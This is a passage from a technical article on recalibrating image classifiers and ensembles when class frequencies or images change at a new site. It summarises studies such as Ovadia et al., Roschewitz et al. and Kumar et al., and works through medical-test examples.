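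When outputs are averaged, the prevalence correction has to come after recalibration. For the two independent medical tests, the recalibrated average is 0.941 when both are positive and 0.5 when they disagree. At 10% prevalence, the formula converts these to 0.64 and 0.10, the true rates. Correcting each model's outputs before averaging gives 0.31 and 0.17 instead.

In *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) tested a version of this correction on 30 medical tasks, with images that included X-rays, MRI scans and endoscopy. They fitted a temperature and a shift for each class on the old calibration set, weighting each case by the new frequency of its class divided by the old one. In the example above, ill patients would get a weight of 0.2 and healthy ones 1.8. The method needs an estimate of the new frequencies but no new labels.

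Godau and colleagues tested the trained networks on samples in which one class was up to ten times as common as another. The class-wise calibration error grew with the imbalance, even with temperature scaling. The weighted fit kept the error close to zero, even when the estimated class frequencies were slightly wrong. On the 24 two-class tasks, it also cut the error rate by a quarter on average compared with no recalibration. They found that only one of 53 papers that had used the same datasets mentioned recalibration.

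The test partly favoured the method because the researchers changed the class frequencies by leaving out cases from the same datasets, which kept the images within each class the same. A real screening programme may find smaller and earlier tumours than a specialist clinic, and then the formula is only approximate. The researchers call for a further check on data from the new site.

### When the images change

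The best-known early test of calibration on altered images is by Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*. They trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and tested them on images with 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur, at five intensities. They fitted temperatures only on clean images. These are the median ECEs over all the corrupted versions, along with the upper quartile, which a quarter of the versions exceeded:

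| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Single network, temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| MC dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Average of ten networks | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

A temperature fitted on clean images still helped, but much less as the corruption increased. The ensembles degraded least. Extra parameters alone didn't explain their advantage, since doubling the number of filters in a single network brought no improvement under medium or heavy corruption. Five networks were enough for most of the gain.

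Temperature scaling could also make calibration worse. On a dataset of clicks on online advertisements, where the researchers replaced some of the input categories with random ones, it raised a single network's median ECE from 0.097 to 0.113. The ensemble's median ECE was 0.100, no better than the unscaled single network's, though its Brier score was better. None of the ensembles in these experiments were recalibrated, so the results don't show whether an ensemble would benefit from temperature scaling.

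Among later networks, Minderer and colleagues found that larger models were better calibrated under such shifts, the reverse of the pattern on ordinary test images. The newest models that Hekler and colleagues tested were underconfident on ImageNet. Altered images usually raise confidence relative to accuracy, which partly offset this underconfidence. On ImageNet-V2, a newly collected test set, the ECE of these models was 0.022 to 0.037 lower than on the original images, while that of the older models was 0.016 to 0.051 higher.

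Recalibration on clean images removes this useful underconfidence. For one of the new models, EVA, temperature scaling raised the ECE by 0.018 at the second-highest level of corruption and by 0.034 at the highest. But relying on underconfidence seems risky. When Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned networks on skin images and then corrupted the test images, calibration got worse as accuracy fell, in both new and old designs. They suspect the advantage on ImageNet came from pretraining on huge numbers of similar photographs.

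Karandikar and colleagues chose the temperature to minimize a smoothed version of the binned ECE instead of the log loss. This gave lower calibration errors than ordinary temperature scaling, particularly on corrupted CIFAR images.

### Eight datasets with realistic changes

Artificial blur isn't necessarily a good guide to what happens at a new hospital. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, used changes that occur in practice:

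| Task | Classes | What differs in the new data |
|---|---|---|
| Animals (Living17) | 17 | Other varieties of the same animals |
| Objects and animals (Entity30) | 30 | Other varieties within each category |
| Wildlife photographs | 182 | Cameras in other places |
| Everyday objects (DomainNet) | 345 | Drawings, paintings and clip art instead of photographs |
| Tissue images | 2 | Other hospitals and staining |
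| Chest X-rays | 2 | Other scanners and patients |
| Diabetic eye disease | 5 | Other cameras and countries |
| Breast density on mammograms | 4 | Other scanners |

In four of the eight, the class frequencies changed as well. The researchers trained 420 models, some from random weights, in six designs, and others from foundation models such as CLIP and DINOv2. The training methods were cross-entropy, label smoothing, focal loss, a penalty on confident outputs, and that penalty combined with label smoothing. The recalibration methods included temperature scaling and isotonic regression.

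Without recalibration, combining the penalty with label smoothing gave models trained from scratch the lowest ECE on new data for seven of the eight datasets. After recalibration, no training method was consistently better than plain cross-entropy. Models that started from foundation models were better calibrated on the new data with every recalibration method tested, and a separate test indicated that this came from the pretraining, not the models' size.

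For single models, the most reliable method was to add photographs of textures, unrelated to the task, to the calibration set. The researchers added about one texture for every ten ordinary images and labelled each as equally likely to belong to every class. This may help because it lowers the network's confidence. Suppose a two-class network has a confidence of 0.95 on 1,000 calibration images and gets 95% right, and also has a confidence of 0.95 on 100 textures. The best single confidence for the mixture is (950 + 50) / 1,100, or 0.91. The network is then underconfident on familiar images but better calibrated on new ones where its accuracy has fallen to 90%. In the experiments, too, better calibration on new data often meant worse calibration on familiar data.

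Roschewitz and colleagues built ensembles by averaging random groups of three models from the pool. Averaging improved calibration on the new data under every recalibration strategy. Whether it was better to average or recalibrate first depended on the data. Calibrate-then-pool had the lower ECE every time on new data, while pool-then-calibrate had the lower ECE on familiar data for five of the eight datasets, much as in the earlier experiments.

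Calibrating predictions before averaging them leaves the average underconfident on familiar data, which offsets some of the overconfidence on new data. Suppose the average has a confidence of 0.74 and an accuracy of 80% on familiar data, and these fall to 0.68 and 65% on new data. The average goes from 6 points underconfident to 3 points overconfident. If the average itwere correctly recalibrated, so that its confidence started at 0.80 and fell to 0.75, it would go from no gap to 10 points overconfident. Adding textures to the calibration set often made the ensembles worse, possibly because it made them even more underconfident.

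Roschewitz and colleagues recommend calibrating each model before pooling their predictions if the ensemble will be used on data that differ from the calibration data. This is reasonable if a large difference is likely and nobody can label new cases. But calibrating first lowers the ensemble's confidence by an amount that won't necessarily match its overconfidence at a particular new hospital.

### Combining a standard and a robust model

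Recalibrating members before averaging can also stop an overconfident member from dominating the average. In *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift*, Kumar, Ma and colleagues (2022) combined a standard model with a robust one, trained to avoid clues that may fail on other data. The standard model is usually more accurate on familiar data and the robust one on new data. They set each model's temperature so that its mean confidence on familiar data equalled its accuracy, then averaged the probabilities.

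Their theory assumes that the two models' outputs are independent within each class and that all classes are equally common. If both models are also calibrated, adding their logits, which is then the product rule, gives the most accurate combination possible. What happens on new data depends on the clues that the standard model relies on:

- If the clues are missing, its probabilities are all equal and the combined prediction is the robust model's. For example, a model may have learned to recognize bears by the shaggy coat of the sloth bear, which polar bears lack.
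- If the evidence in both models weakens by the same factor, both become overconfident to the same degree. The combination still picks the best class.
- If the clues now point to the wrong class, the combination's accuracy falls between those of the two models.

These results are about accuracy and don't imply that the combined probability is right. They also require the class frequencies to stay the same. Kumar and colleagues warn that if the frequencies change substantially, the combination can do worse than the robust model alone.

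Results on 11 natural shifts agreed well with the theory. The combination was right on 74.5% of the new data on average, compared with 72.3% for the robust model and 65.2% for the standard one. It was also the most accurate on familiar data, at 90.3%. The researchers averaged probabilities in these tests because doing so was somewhat more reliable on new data than adding logits.

They also tested three datasets that earlier researchers had built so that a misleading clue in the training data was reversed in the new data. In one, most water birds in the training photographs had water behind them, and the new photographs swapped the backgrounds. Accuracy on the worst-affected group was 60.4% for the standard model, 88.1% for the robust model and 81.1% for the combination.

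Recalibration gave each model a more appropriate influence on the combined prediction, and raised accuracy on unfamiliar data from 73.1% to 74.7% across all 14 datasets. Choosing the weights to maximise accuracy on familiar data gave only 72.1%, presumably because those weights favoured the standard model.

The ensemble's members didn't stay calibrated on new data. The standard model's average ECE rose from 0.016 on familiar data to 0.113 on new data, and the robust model's rose from 0.023 to 0.068. For satellite images of land in Africa, the standard model was 6 points more confident than the robust one and 5 points less accurate. Kumar and colleagues give calibration errors for the members but not for their average, so the study supports the ensemble as a better classifier but provides little evidence about whether its output can serve as a probability.

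### When the members' disagreement changes

A temperature fitted to an average depends on how the members' errors overlapped in the calibration set. The two medical tests show what can go wrong. With independent errors, a temperature of 0.5 correctly raises an average of 0.8 to 0.941. Suppose the models keep giving outputs of 0.8 and 0.2 at a new hospital, and half of its patients are ill:

| At the new hospital | Accuracy of each model | Share of patients on whom they agree | Correct probability when both output 0.8 | ECE with the old temperature |
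|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing has changed | 80% | 68% | 0.941 | 0 |
| The models share more errors | 80% | 84% | 0.857 | 0.071 |
| The models share no errors | 80% | 60% | 1.00 | 0.035 |
| More errors, still independent | 72% | 60% | 0.873 | 0.041 |

In the second row, each model is still perfectly calibrated, but the average is overconfident because agreement between the models is now weaker evidence. Checking each model separately would not reveal the problem. A new scanner could cause this if the same artefact misled both models.

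The last row may help explain why ensembles coped well with corrupted images. A single model would have an ECE of 0.076 there, since its confidence stays at 0.80 while its accuracy falls to 72%. The two models also disagree more, which lowers the confidence of the recalibrated average from 0.80 to 0.76, a drop nearly half as large as the loss of accuracy. That this happened in the ensembles Ovadia and colleagues tested is a guess. JUCAL's separate parameter for disagreement doesn't remove the problem, because it was also fitted on the old calibration set.

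### With no new labels, or only a few

The last two rows of the table also show that the models' outputs, without labels, aren't always enough to find the right temperature. Every combination of outputs is as common in one row as in the other, so the models agree equally often in both. Yet the old temperature makes the average underconfident in one and overconfident in the other. A change in how often the models agree is still a good reason to distrust the old temperature.

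If only the class frequencies have changed, unlabelled cases are enough to estimate the new ones. Suppose a classifier flags 80% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones, and it flags 17% of all patients at a new hospital. The prevalence there must be 10%, since 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.17. Medical records or epidemiological studies can also provide the prevalence. If the images have changed too, the 80% and 10% may no longer hold, which would make the estimate wrong.

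One can also prepare for changed images by altering the calibration images before fitting the recalibration map. Tomani (2021) does this in *Post Hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios* and reports substantially better calibration on shifted data. Roschewitz and colleagues point out that this works only to the extent that the alterations resemble the changes that later occur.

A few labels from the new site allow a direct check. With 100 randomly chosen patients and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error of the accuracy is 4 percentage points. A gap of 15 points between confidence and accuracy would be obvious, but a gap of 5 could easily be chance. A hundred labels are enough to justify refitting a single temperature or shift, but hardly enough for a calibration map with more parameters. The patients have to be chosen at random, because if doctors follow up only those the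 system flags, the disease will look more common than it is.

Even a labelled sample of 100 patients could separate the two cases that unlabelled data can't. The models would agree on about 60 of the patients. All 60 of those predictions would be right if the models share no errors, compared with about 52 if each model has become less accurate.
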